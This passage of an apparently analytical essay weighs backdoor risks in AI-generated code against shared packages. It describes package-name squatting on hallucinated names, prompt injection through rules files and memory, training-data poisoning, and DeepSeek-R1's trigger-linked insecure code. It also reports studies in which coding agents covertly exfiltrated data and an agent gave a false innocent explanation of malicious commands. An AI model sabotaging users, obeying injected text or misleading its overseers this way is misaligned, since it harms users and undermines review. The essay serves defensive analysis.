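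Ding and Stevens tested each module by giving it the same inputs as the original and comparing the results. This can show that a replacement does what the original did, but it would miss a backdoor triggered by an input that wasn't tested. Their modules are also a shared collection that anyone can copy and later update, so a practice that used them would still rely on someone else's project.

Supporters of generated code make exceptions for harder software. Ronacher would keep packages that handle graphics or internet protocols. Huntley, in an essay quoted in Conffab's *what is the point of libraries now that you can just generate* (2025), would generate most libraries but not cryptography. He had tried generating cryptography and called the results "comical".

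The strongest reply is that when someone finds a flaw in a package, the maintainer can fix it once, and thousands of projects get the fix with their next update. *will ai make package managers redundant* (2026) points out that this doesn't happen with generated code: "Nobody else is running your exact output, so there's no community finding bugs". Ralph Haygood, commenting on Lawson's post, thought it preposterous to replace a small library that millions of websites had used for ten years with dependence on a "gigantic, continually changing statistical model". Since the three hundred lines have no maintainer, an attacker would instead go after the model Haygood describes, the coding tool, or any work by other people that the agent read or installed while writing them.

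### Packages that don't exist yet

An agent that writes a program usually also chooses the packages the program depends on. It may choose a package that attackers hijacked that day, or an unsafe version of a legitimate one. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) cites an analysis of 36,870 AI-assisted recommendations for upgrading packages, in which 27.76% of the suggested versions were invented. Some of the recommendations led to malware.

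Models also invent packages. As USENIX explains, an attacker can ask a model for code, note any package in the answer that doesn't exist, and register a malicious package under that name. Anyone who later gets the same name from the model may install it. Before the attacker registers the name, the installation fails with an error that a developer or agent would probably notice. Afterwards the installation succeeds, so the mistake is both dangerous and harder to spot.

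Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, measured how often models invent package names. In April 2026 he gave 39,969 programming requests to each of five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. In November he checked the package names in the answers against PyPI and npm. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of package mentions referred to packages that didn't exist when the model named them, and 2.2% to 3.4% of the answers contained at least one such package.

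Models repeat the same invented package names often enough that an attacker could choose in advance which ones to register. Churilov found 2,282 different invented names, and all five models produced 104 of them. Those 104 account for 42% of all mentions of invented names (2,699 of 6,363). An attacker who registered one of them could reach users of several companies' models. However, registries block some of these names. When Churilov reported an earlier, longer list, PyPI replied that outsiders could register 41 of the names on it, and the security company Socket judged that 12 of the 18 npm names were available.

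Within about six months, somebody had registered 25 of the 2,282 names. One of those packages contained malware, and npm removed it. Two were empty, and Churilov did not inspect the other 22. Researchers and defenders also register such names to keep attackers from using them, so a registration alone does not prove an attack.

If the registered names come up as often as the others, these figures imply that about one answer in 86,000 would have named the package known to be malicious. If all 22 uninspected packages were malicious too, the rate would be about one in 3,700. The risk is small for one dental practice but larger across everybody who generates code, and it could grow as attackers register more names. The models also suggested at least 23 other package names that had previously hosted malware, which the registries removed.

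Churilov also accidentally tested whether publishing the names attracts attackers. His list of names common to all five models was public from 30 April to 7 November. In the main comparison, nobody registered any of 87 published names, compared with 2 registered out of 101 similar unpublished names. But the groups were so small that he could have detected an increase only if the registration rate had risen from about 1% to more than 10%.

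His models answered from memory, but many coding agents can look packages up. *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain* (2025) found that telling models to check that their packages exist, then regenerate the code, halved the rate of invented packages. But a package that an attacker has already registered passes that check. Such a package would start with few users, so it might stay up for weeks or months if scanners missed it.

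### Hostile text and compromised tools

Coding agents read a lot of text that their users didn't write, such as other people's code, web pages, and the files of coding rules that developers often download to guide them. Agents can mistake instructions in that text for instructions from the user, a weakness known as prompt injection. In *Your AI, My Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) put hostile instructions in rules files and tested them on the coding tools Cursor and GitHub Copilot, using 2025 models. The agents carried out the instructions in 41% to 84% of attempts, depending on the setup.

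Liu and colleagues let the agents run commands without asking for approval, as many developers do. They measured whether the agents ran unauthorised commands, not whether the agents added backdoors to a program. Still, an agent that obeys a stranger's instruction to send out passwords might well obey one to add a few lines of code.

The hostile text doesn't have to look like an instruction. *NameTrap* (2026) describes an attack in which variable names in existing code lead agents to write vulnerable code. The paper also tested a simple defence, a reminder to write secure code, on six coding agents running a small Qwen model. The reminder didn't help consistently. With it, the attack's overall success rate against Claude Code rose from 25% to 29%, and its success rate against OpenHands for one type of flaw rose from 20% to 50%.

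An attacker can also use the memory in which some assistants store a user's preferences between conversations. *Insecure Coding Preferences in Long-Term Memory* (2026) identified 17 requests for which ChatGPT wrote safe code until the researchers planted an insecure preference in its memory, and 14 such requests for Gemini. A flaw that an attacker causes this way is a backdoor that looks like a mistake, and it could last for years, as accidental vulnerabilities on npm often do.

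A backdoor could also come from the coding tool, which passes the user's request to the model and puts the model's code into the program. An attacker who controlled the tool could change the request or the code. Mosajjal, in *AI Coding May Change Which Dependencies We Keep*, notes that an agent that helps remove a package "still depends on tools, plugins and reference material". LiteLLM, a package that was attacked, had over 95 million downloads a month, according to *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*. The malicious version stole credentials, but on McMahon's computer it ran inside a code editor, where it could also have altered the code that models wrote.

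A popular coding tool is shared software, so users and security companies would probably notice an obvious attack on it within hours, as they did with axios. But withdrawing the tool wouldn't remove the code it had already written. If 10,000 people had built programs with the malicious version, somebody would have to check 10,000 different programs, most of which no outsider knows about.

### Corrupted training data and hostile models

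Language models learn to program from large collections of code, much of it public, and an attacker could add corrupted examples to them. *Security of Language Models for Code* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reviews 68 papers on attacks on such models and defences against them. In a typical attack, the corrupted examples teach the model to produce what the attacker wants when a trigger appears, such as a particular variable name or a word in a comment. The model works normally the rest of the time. One of the papers showed that such an attack can make a model much more likely to write vulnerable code.

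Many of the defences look for unusual examples in the training data, remove them and retrain the model, which the company that made the model can do but a dentist who uses it can't. An attacker would have to get the corrupted examples into the data long before anyone wrote the booking page, without knowing which programs the model would later write. Corrupting the training data therefore suits an attacker who wants access to many programs, or to any program of a certain kind, better than one targeting a particular practice.

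A model could also act against its user without an attacker's help if training gave it an aim or association its makers didn't intend. The best-documented possible case is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned certain political topics. Researchers found this by testing the model on thousands of prompts.

### One generator, many programs

The booking page may be unique, but the generator that produced it, meaning the model and the coding tool, may have millions of users. One fault there could put backdoors into many programs that have no code in common. How far an attack could spread, and whether testing the model would reveal it, depends on where the fault lies:

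| Where the fault lies | Programs it could reach | Could testing the model reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| An invented package name | Any whose agent installs the package | It could reveal the name, but not who will register it |
| Hostile text | Those built while the agent has the text | Only if testers use similar text |
| A compromised coding tool | Those built before someone repairs the tool | Only if testers use the same tool |
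| Corrupted training data | Any whose prompt or code contains the trigger | Only if testers happen to use the trigger |
| A model acting against its user | Potentially any that the model writes | Only if it behaves the same way in tests |

There is good evidence that models repeat their accidental flaws. *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (2026) found that each model had its own pattern of weaknesses, which reappeared in unrelated kinds of programs. With some models, certain visible features of a website almost always came with the same hidden flaw. An attacker who knew which model had written the booking page might guess the page's weaknesses without seeing the code.

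Some weaknesses are common to several models. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) gave three models identical requests for small automation programs and found the same types of flaw in all three, with only three vulnerabilities unique to one model. Changing models would help less than it seems, because the new one may have many of the same weaknesses, although models can differ in how often they produce them.

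A backdoor that recurred across generated programs would be hard to trace from one to the next. When someone finds a malicious package in a registry, investigators can search the registry for copies, as they did with the clusters of near-identical packages that Ohm and colleagues described. But a generator can write the same backdoor differently each time, so a scanner that matches known files would find nothing. A scanner could still look for what the code does, such as contacting a particular address, but only if the owners let it examine their programs.

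### Testing the generator

Outsiders can examine a code generator without seeing anyone's private code, by giving it many requests and checking what it writes. Publishing a problem they find could protect all the generator's users, including those who never look at their own programs. Like a popular package, a popular generator can have many people checking it.

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code more often when prompts mentioned certain politically sensitive topics. The security company combined 50 coding tasks with 121 descriptions of who the code was for, some of which mentioned topics sensitive to the Chinese government. It sent each combination to each model five times, making 30,250 prompts per model, and another AI model graded the security of the code. Without any trigger words,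 19% of DeepSeek-R1's answers were vulnerable. When the prompt said that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% were.

In a separate trial, CrowdStrike asked the model for a complete website and included several of the sensitive topics in the request. The model built a working site that never checked who was logged in, so anyone could open the page for managing users' accounts. Every repeated attempt had severe flaws, while websites for a football fan club had much milder ones.

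CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests the cause could be emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave one way has bad side effects elsewhere. DeepSeek may have trained the model to follow the Communist Party's values, and the model may have learned to associate some groups with negative behaviour in general.

The result for Tibet is less certain than it looks. Each description received 250 answers, so at 27.2%, 68 were vulnerable, about 20 more than the usual rate would produce. Among 121 descriptions, a few would have high rates by chance. CrowdStrike reports that several differences were statistically significant, but it doesn't say whether it allowed for the number of comparisons. CrowdStrike also checked the AI grader against a person's judgement of 85 answers and found it was wrong about 9% of the time.

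*SecDrift* (Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran, 2026) found no comparable effect when prompts said the code was for an industry such as healthcare or nuclear power. Automatic checks flagged 11.4% of the programs written for a named industry and 14.0% of those written for neutral prompts, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The industries weren't politically sensitive, so this doesn't contradict CrowdStrike's result, but it suggests that mentioning something important in a prompt doesn't always make a model's code less secure.

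They also examined by hand 90 programs from six categories of flaw in which the automatic checks had found nothing, and 24 were vulnerable. The checks had missed flaws in 14 of the 15 programs in the category of cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker run code in other visitors' browsers.

The number of prompts needed to expose a backdoor depends on how rare its trigger is. The earlier formula for n independent observers applies here, with prompts in place of observers. With CrowdStrike's 30,250 prompts, testers who recognised every backdoor they saw would have about a 95% chance of exposing one that appears once in 10,000 prompts. If they recognised only half, the chance would be about 78%. But if the trigger were the name of one dental practice, more prompts would hardly help unless the testers thought to include that name. CrowdStrike succeeded partly because political biases were,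 as it acknowledges, fairly easy to anticipate.

A test also applies only to the version tested, and a model can change without its users knowing. Churilov asked for DeepSeek V3.2, but some responses from the same period carried the identifier of a later model, deepseek-v4-flash. He couldn't tell whether the change came during his experiment or shortly afterwards. By then, a customer who trusted a published test of V3.2 might have been using a model the test didn't cover.

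## Who reviews agent-written code, and how often does one reviewer notice?

Tests of a code generator are likely to miss a backdoor meant for one dental practice, so catching it may depend on somebody reading the practice's own code. In public projects, a person now helps review most merged agent-written changes, though often the only human reviewer is the person who ran the agent. In experiments, 65% of developers noticed a textbook flaw that researchers had planted, but only 6% noticed that their own coding agent was sabotaging them.

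### How many people look?

Coding agents submit much of their work to public projects as pull requests, which record who commented. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 of these in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars and found no recorded review for 61%. Of the 12,975 with a review, AI systems alone reviewed 59%, people alone reviewed 10%, and both reviewed 31%. A person therefore visibly took part in reviewing only 16% of all the agents' pull requests.

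Some of that participation was slight. Duma and colleagues counted remarks such as "lgtm" (looks good to me) and "thanks" as human review because they couldn't reliably separate them from detailed criticism. More than a quarter of the human comments were commands to an AI tool, such as to fix an error. However, a maintainer who read the code carefully and merged it without comment left no record of the review, so the researchers counted that pull request as unreviewed.

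In projects that had both agent-written and human-written pull requests, a person visibly took part in 30.1% of the agent-written ones and 30.8% of the human-written ones. The main difference was how often people reviewed the code without any AI involvement, which happened in 25% of the human-written pull requests that had a review, but only 8% of the agent-written ones.

A second study gives a more encouraging picture. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, retrieved the histories of 2,860 GitHub projects that had at least ten stars and had received both agent-written and human-written pull requests. They looked only at changes that the projects had merged. For each project, they worked out who had taken part in the reviews, then averaged the results across projects:

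| People who took part in the review | Agent-written changes | Human-written changes |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the person who ran the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

By this count, someone other than the author looked at 48% of the human-written changes, while someone other than the person who ran the agent looked at about 25% of the agent-written changes.

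Whether independent review has declined depends on who counts as the author of agent-written code. Agarwal and colleagues point out that if the agent is the author, the person who ran it is an independent reviewer, and about 65% of agent-written changes had at least one such reviewer. If the agent is only a tool, that person is checking their own work.

For backdoors, the answer depends on who the attacker is. If someone has corrupted the model or the coding tool, the person who ran the agent had no part in the attack and could well be surprised by what the code does. If that person is the attacker, as a maintainer like Jia Tan might be, only the 25% figure applies.

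Across all projects combined, the share of merged agent-written changes that no person reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 12% in February 2026, while the share for human-written changes stayed at around 14%. These shares are lower than the averages in the table, which include the early months and weight all projects equally. More agent-written changes now get some review, but Agarwal and colleagues found only a modest increase in reviews that involve anyone besides the person who ran the agent.

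Projects also skip review for some kinds of change more than others. In projects that merged changes without review, nobody reviewed 69% of the agents' changes to tests, 41% of their reorganisations of existing code, and 25% of their bug fixes. Agarwal and colleagues think projects decide what to review by how risky it seems. This is sensible for ordinary mistakes, but an attacker can choose where to put a backdoor. Most of the xz backdoor was in files disguised as test data.

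### Why do the two studies disagree?

In the first study, no person visibly took part in 84% of agents' pull requests. The comparable figure in the second study is 34.5%. At least four differences in method help explain the gap.

The studies cover different periods. Duma and colleagues used AIDev, a public collection of agents' pull requests. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) used reviews from January to July 2025 in the same collection. More than half of merged agent-written changes still went unreviewed then, and most of the improvement that Agarwal and colleagues observed came later.

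Agarwal and colleagues counted only merged pull requests, whereas Duma and colleagues also counted unmerged ones. If an agent submits a poor change and the maintainers ignore it, it adds to the unreviewed total only in Duma and colleagues' study. Merged changes are more relevant here because a backdoor can't reach users through a change that nobody merges.

The share of agents' pull requests with no recorded review also depends on which projects are counted. It fell from 61% to 29% when Duma and colleagues looked only at projects with both agent-written and human-written pull requests, as the other study did throughout. Many of the unreviewed pull requests must therefore have been in projects where the collection had no human-written ones.

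Finally, one study pools pull requests and so describes the typical change, while the other averages the rates of individual projects to describe the typical project. Suppose one project merges 900 agent-written changes without review, and another reviews all 100 of its own. Pooling the changes gives an unreviewed share of 90%, while averaging the two projects' rates gives 50%, and both figures are correct.

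For a change merged today, the 12% from February 2026 is probably the best guide. But it measures only whether somebody took part in a review, not how closely they read the code. Half of the agent-written changes that Agarwal and colleagues studied had no review comments, compared with 38% of the human-written ones. Projects also merged agent-written changes faster. In early 2026 the median agent-written change waited two to three hours, compared with about eight for the median human-written change.

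### What happens in private?

Both studies cover public projects, most of which presumably have users besides their authors, so the findings are about shared agent-written code. The dentist's booking page would be in a private folder, where researchers can't count the comments and there may be no pull request.

Sonar's 2026 survey of more than 1,100 professional developers offers some indirect evidence. Respondents said AI accounted for 42% of the code they committed (saved to a project's permanent record). Although 96% didn't fully trust AI-generated code, only 48% said they always checked it before committing it.

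The 48% is a share of developers, not of code. The other 52% includes both developers who skip the check once a year and developers who never check, so most AI-generated code could still get some kind of check. But checking may not mean reading the code. A developer who runs the program and sees that it works might reasonably say they checked it, and a well-made backdoor would pass that test.

Sonar also sells software for checking code, so it benefits if people believe that developers check too little. In *AI-generated code, AI-generated findings, and the verification bottleneck*, SRLabs, which audits code, advises readers not to treat the exact percentages as universal truth. But it thinks the general direction is right and that the amount of code is growing faster than the capacity to verify it.

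The developers in the survey could at least read the code they were committing. A dentist who builds a web page by talking to an agent usually can't, and surveys of professional developers don't cover people like that. Since 52% of professionals sometimes skip the check, people who can't program probably do no better.

### How often does one reviewer notice a planted flaw?

Experimenters who plant flaws in code can measure a reviewer's catch rate, the share of those flaws that the reviewer finds. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 people, most of them professional developers, to review about 140 lines of Java code for managing employees' holidays. The researchers didn't tell participants that the study was about security.

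Each participant's code had one of two security flaws. In the first version, the program put user input directly into a database command, so an attacker could type commands of their own. This flaw, called SQL injection, appears in most textbooks on the subject. In the second version, the program accepted a number without checking that it was within limits, so a user could gain something by entering a negative one. Both flaws came from trusting user input and were visible in the code.

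Of the 80 reviewers given code with the textbook flaw, 52 found it (65%). Of the 66 given code with the less familiar one, only 14 did (21%). The two groups were about equally likely to find an ordinary bug that the researchers had also planted, so a difference in effort doesn't seem to explain the gap. Reviewers who found the textbook flaw often said they knew the pattern or had seen it before.

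Braz and colleagues then told the people who had missed the flaw that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying where or what kind. Another 13 people found the textbook flaw and seven found the unfamiliar one. Several said they had been checking whether the code worked and hadn't thought about security until the warning. But 60 of the 146 still didn't find the flaw, though the code fits on a few screens.

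The warning in this experiment was always true, which probably made people search harder than they would after a routine reminder. A reviewer who is warned of a possible backdoor before every change will soon learn that almost none of the changes contain one.

These flaws were also simpler than a careful attacker's would be. The researchers had not tried to hide them, and the reviewers had little else to read. The results are a fair guide to how often one person would notice a backdoor that looks like a common mistake, but they probably overstate the chance of noticing one that was carefully hidden.

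Evidence from real projects is less encouraging, even for secrets in plain view. In *Trust but Verify?*, Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala looked for security problems in 4,022 pull requests by coding agents, including passwords and access keys written directly into the code. Human and automated review together missed 81% of the genuine secrets before the code was merged. The agents' human collaborators had added about two thirds of these secrets. A reviewer who knows what an access key looks like can recognise one without understanding the rest of the program, so reviewers probably missed many of these secrets because they didn't look.

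### When the coding agent is the saboteur

*Coding With "Enemy"* (2026) is the closest experiment to the dentist's situation. More than 100 developers each spent about five hours building software with an AI agent that was secretly sabotaging their work, and 94% of them failed to detect it. The agents used one of four models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

RDEL's newsletter summary of the study, *How well can developers detect sabotage from an AI coding agent?*, describes 107 participants building an online shop in Python, in five stages that each had to pass automatic tests. The agent's hidden task was to send customers' personal data, which the researchers had invented, to an outside address. Most participants should have been well prepared to notice, as 86% reported a security-related background and 70% had more than three years of coding experience.

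These developers did worse than those who reviewed the Java code, possibly for several reasons. They had a shop to finish, and the tests checked whether it worked but not whether it did anything else. Five hours of work with an agent produces far more code than 140 lines. They may also have come to trust the agent because it did most of what they asked. The same reasons would apply to someone building a booking page.

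However, the participants knew that no real customer would suffer, so some may have been less careful than at work. They also had only one afternoon, while a developer who maintained the shop for a year might notice the strange address in a record of network traffic. The 94% therefore measures what people miss while building a program and doesn't show how long the sabotage would last.

A much smaller experiment had a similar result. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models*, corrupted a model that suggests code as people type. Nine of ten participants accepted at least one malicious suggestion. With only ten people, the true rate could plausibly be from about 55% to nearly 100%. People are also more likely to accept one bad suggestion than to miss every sign of an attack, so the two studies' percentages aren't directly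 comparable.

### Do people think about security when they use AI?

Two other studies from 2026 suggest that developers often know about security but don't apply what they know when an AI writes the code. The studies mainly recorded whether people noticed the AI's ordinary omissions. Neither study planted a backdoor, but these omissions are a reasonable stand-in for a backdoor disguised as an omission.

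Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, interviewed 15 professional engineers about security, then watched 14 of them complete a programming task with Google's Gemini. Six worked on a file-upload function in which the researchers had planted a flaw that could mix up users' files. None of the 14 mentioned security in their first request to the model, although they had just discussed it. Only two caught security problems that the instructions hadn't mentioned.

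One of the two engineers, working on a feature that let users edit their own profiles, saw that the AI's code accepted a user's claimed identity without checking it, so anyone could edit anyone else's profile. The same mistake on a medical booking page would let one patient change another's appointments. The other engineer found more problems by asking the AI whether it had any other security concerns.

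The sample was small, and the sessions were short and had no real consequences. One participant said the result was good enough for the study but wouldn't have satisfied him at work. Still, the interview probably made people more alert to security than usual, so the study may overstate how alert they normally are.

Bappy and colleagues conclude that AI moves thinking about security from writing code to reviewing it. Someone who writes the profile feature by hand has to decide how the program will identify the user. When an agent writes it, the agent makes that decision, and the person has to notice afterwards if it was a bad one. The researchers also found that years of experience did not reliably predict who would notice.

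Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, gave 44 professional developers two programming tasks, one with the AI assistant GitHub Copilot and one without. One task was to connect securely to a server, and the other was to let a program read a user's Gmail account with the user's permission. The developers were told in advance that the researchers would judge their code for security.

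No solution was fully secure, with or without AI. Only four of the 44 developers said they thought their own code was insecure after the connection task, and seven said so after the Gmail task. The researchers didn't count neutral answers as recognising a problem, so some of the others may have been unsure. The security standard was also strict, and code that falls short of best practice isn't always easy to attack.

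Copilot made little difference to security, but it helped people produce much more working code. In the Gmail task, 20 of the 22 developers who used it finished a working program, in an average of 23 minutes. Without it, 10 of 22 did, in an average of 62 minutes. If AI helps people produce twice as many working programs with the same flaws, each reviewer has twice as much to check.

### What makes a reviewer look harder?

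Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 practitioners with code review experience. Most didn't reject a change just because AI had written it. They were more willing to spend time reviewing a change if it had a limited scope, a clear reason, evidence of testing, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code.

These checks are sensible ways to avoid wasting time on careless work, but they wouldn't help much against an attacker, who can pass them all. Jia Tan answered questions and maintained xz for more than two years. A coding agent can write a clear explanation and tests for malicious code as easily as for any other code.

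Telling reviewers that AI wrote the code may not change much either. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026), each participant reviewed four pieces of code. The researchers randomly varied whether a note said the author had used AI, and whether the author was senior or junior. The author's seniority affected the reviews, but the note about AI did not. This is reassuring about fairness to people who use AI, but it also suggests that an AI label alone won't make reviewers more suspicious.

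Agent-written code may be harder to review for several reasons. To find out what developers think these are, Agarwal and colleagues used AI to help analyse 3,100 articles and online discussions about code review. Many writers complained that there was too much code to read properly. Others said that agents' code looks so tidy that "polish can lower the reviewer's guard", or that nobody could explain why the agent had written it that way.

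The last problem seems especially relevant to backdoors. When a colleague's code contacts an unfamiliar address, the reviewer can ask why, and a vague answer is a warning sign. An agent will probably give a fluent answer whether or not it is true. In the LiteLLM attack, Claude Code at first gave McMahon an innocent explanation for malicious commands.

Agarwal and colleagues present these ideas as hypotheses for other researchers to test, but the ideas fit Sonar's survey, in which 38% of developers said that AI-generated code takes more effort to review than a colleague's. Rahman and colleagues also cite an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

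### Do reviewers check less over time?

Someone who has approved hundreds of harmless changes may start to approve new ones out of habit. To look for this, Yu and colleagues studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten pull requests written by agents. They compared the first half of each person's reviews with the second half.

Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews to 36.8%. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving and 28% became less so. The rise is bigger between the first and last tenths of reviews, from 27.9% to 42.4%, but that comparison pools everyone's reviews, so it gives more weight to the few people who did the most. Over the same range, comments on specific lines of code fell from an average of 1.01 per review to 0.79.

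Another possible explanation is that the agents improved and their later code deserved more approvals. All four main agents in the study received updates during 2025, and Yu and colleagues did not directly measure the quality of the agents' code.

Yu and colleagues make three arguments for habituation. The first is that approvals of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. This is true, but better agents would produce the same pattern.

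Their second argument is that a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the date did. If the agents had improved, approvals should have depended on the date. This is better evidence, but the two effects are hard to separate because each reviewer gained experience as the months passed.

They also argue that reviewers who were merely learning to trust good code would have kept inspecting it as closely, whereas the people whose approvals rose most also cut their comments most. But fewer comments don't show that reviewers looked less carefully, because someone who reads every line of a good change may have nothing to say. The median wait for a review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, but that doesn't show how carefully reviewers looked either, because most of it was probably time in a queue.

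Habituation is therefore plausible but unproven. None of these studies tested it directly, which would mean planting flaws in a reviewer's normal work at different times and comparing the catch rates.

This result and the growth in review coverage could both be right, though Agarwal and colleagues see them as opposing. Projects may have started reviewing more agent-written changes while individual reviewers looked at each one less carefully. The two trends also barely overlap in time, since the habituation data end in July 2025 and most of the growth in coverage came later.

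Habituation is also a reasonable response to experience, which makes it hard to prevent. If one change in 10,000 contains a backdoor, a person who reviews five changes a day, 250 days a year, will see one about every eight years. Until then, every hour spent looking for backdoors will seem wasted. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and having a second person check long runs of approvals, but a dental practice with one outside developer can't easily do either.

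### What is one review worth?

A reviewer can catch a backdoor only if somebody asks for a review and the reviewer then notices it. Multiplying the two rates gives a rough estimate of how often review would catch a backdoor in an agent-written change:

| What the backdoor resembles | Reviewers who noticed | Caught if people review 65.5% of changes | Caught if people review 88% |
|---|---|---|---|
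| A textbook flaw | 65% | 43% | 57% |
| A less familiar flaw | 21% | 14% | 19% |
| Sabotage by the developer's own agent | 6% | 4% | 5% |

The 65.5% is the average project's share from Agarwal and colleagues, and the 88% is the share of all merged changes in February 2026. The estimates assume that each review is done by one person as careful as the participants in the experiments. This overestimates a reviewer who only writes "lgtm" and underestimates a team of security experts.

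Even so, the table suggests that having a person review every change would now help less than improving the reviews. Increasing coverage from 88% to 100% would raise the chance of catching the less familiar flaw from 19% to 21%. If reviewers spotted it as often as they spot the textbook flaw, the chance would rise from 19% to 57%.

More reviewers would also help, if they caught flaws independently of one another. By the earlier formula, five reviewers with a 21% catch rate would have about a 70% chance of catching the flaw. At a 6% catch rate, it would take 12 reviewers to have a better than even chance and 49 to reach 95%. A dentist might pay one developer to read three hundred lines of code, but probably not 12. Even 12 might not be enough, because reviewers may share blind spots. Many in the Java experiment missed the same unfamiliar flaw despite a warning.

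A catch rate also doesn't measure how quickly backdoors are caught. Suppose 100 practices each have a booking page with a backdoor like the less familiar flaw, and each pays one developer to review the page before it opens to patients. About 21 would catch the backdoor before it could do any harm, which npm didn't do with the axios backdoor. The other 79 would open their pages with the backdoor in place, and might have no reason to look at the code again until something went wrong or somebody wanted a new feature.

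## Can AI reviewers or mathematical proof stand in for missing readers?

Single-use code has few readers, but AI can review it many times, often for a few cents per review. However, repeated reviews by one model tend to miss the same things, so a dozen of them catch much less than a dozen independent reviewers would. A mathematical proof can rule out one kind of failure completely, even if nobody reads the code, but somebody must first state exactly what the code should never do. Neither method replaces the thousands of people who run a popular package and may notice when it misbehaves.

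### How an AI reviewer works

An AI reviewer is usually a coding agent with different instructions. It receives a change to a program and a description of what the change should do. It reads the changed lines and the surrounding code, because a harmless-looking line may cause trouble elsewhere. It may then run the project's tests or write new ones. Finally, it comments on any problems, approves or rejects the change, or repairs the code itself.

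In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude models work this way on 90 changes to Django, a popular set of tools for building websites. Each model reviewed every change at three effort settings, which control how much work it does before answering. The 270 reviews by Opus 5.5, the most expensive model, cost $23.30, or about 9 cents each. Haiku 5.5, the cheapest, cost about half a cent per review.

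At 9 cents each, 12 reviews of the booking page would cost the dentist about a dollar. Reviewing 300 new lines may cost more than reviewing a small change to Django, but probably still much less than an hour of a developer's time. The number of reviews would then depend on how many the owner chose to buy rather than on how many other people used the code.

The practice could also have the page reviewed again whenever a better model came out, which would add a chance of catching a backdoor late.

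### How much do AI reviewers catch?

Yang, Lee and colleagues found in *CyberDual* (2026) that three AI reviewers caught 85% to 91% of planted exploitable bugs, and that a reviewer from a second vendor caught about two thirds of the bugs one vendor's reviewers had missed. The developers who reviewed Java code for planted flaws caught 65% of one kind and 21% of another, but the tasks were too different to compare these rates directly.

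The reviewers in the Django experiment did much worse. Of the 90 changes, 55 were faulty even though they had passed the usual tests, and the reviewers accepted about half of these at the highest of the three settings:

| Model | Faulty changes accepted at low effort | Faulty changes accepted at high effort | Average cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% | 9 cents |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% | 3 cents |
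| Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% | 0.5 cents |

These figures may make AI reviewers look worse than they are. Shen and colleagues chose changes whose faults the usual tests had missed. For 32 of the 55, the original bug report may not have required the behaviour that the change got wrong, so accepting the change could have been reasonable. The reviewers were also told to treat remarks about security as advice, not as grounds for rejection. On the other hand, two of the three researchers work for a company that uses AI review to approve changes, so they had little reason to exaggerate its failures.

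The reviewers rejected correct changes in only 27 of 315 reviews (9%). That false-alarm rate would be far too high for a registry's scanner, but the dentist has just one page to check, so an occasional false alarm would do little harm as long as somebody could tell it was false.

In ordinary projects, people often ignore AI reviewers. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis in which developers acted on 60% of comments by people but only 0.9% to 19.2% of comments by AI reviewers. In the paper's own sample of agent-written pull requests, projects merged 45.2% of those reviewed only by AI and 68.4% of those reviewed only by people.

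Chowdhury and colleagues think noisy comments are part of the reason. They looked at 98 pull requests that only AI had reviewed and that the projects closed without merging. In 59 of them, no more than 30% of the comments mentioned something important, such as a crash, a security flaw or a design problem. But they identified important comments partly by keyword search, which could have missed some.

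A merge rate also doesn't measure how many flaws a reviewer finds. A reviewer that found every flaw might cause more changes to be rejected, and maintainers may leave the AI to review changes they don't want. The reviews are from 2025 or earlier, so newer tools may write better comments. Still, people could miss the warning even when a reviewer notices a backdoor. If the warning is the eighth of ten comments and the other nine are about variable names, a busy developer may skip it, and a dentist may not know which comment matters.

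### AI also reads popular code

Cheap AI review helps shared code as well as single-use code. Project Glasswing, an effort by Anthropic and partner companies to find flaws in important software, had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities in 281 open-source projects by 22 May 2026 (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). *Claude Finds 493 Security Issues in Open-Source Code* (Ticong, 2026) describes a later search of 25 projects. Some findings were protections that had silently stopped working, and others led to fixes in OpenSSH, the login program that the xz backdoor targeted.

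These vulnerabilities show that popular code still contained many flaws that its human readers had missed, though finding them doesn't show how well AI would detect a carefully hidden backdoor. AI could therefore increase the number of effective readers for both shared and single-use code, and popular packages would still have the advantage of many users.

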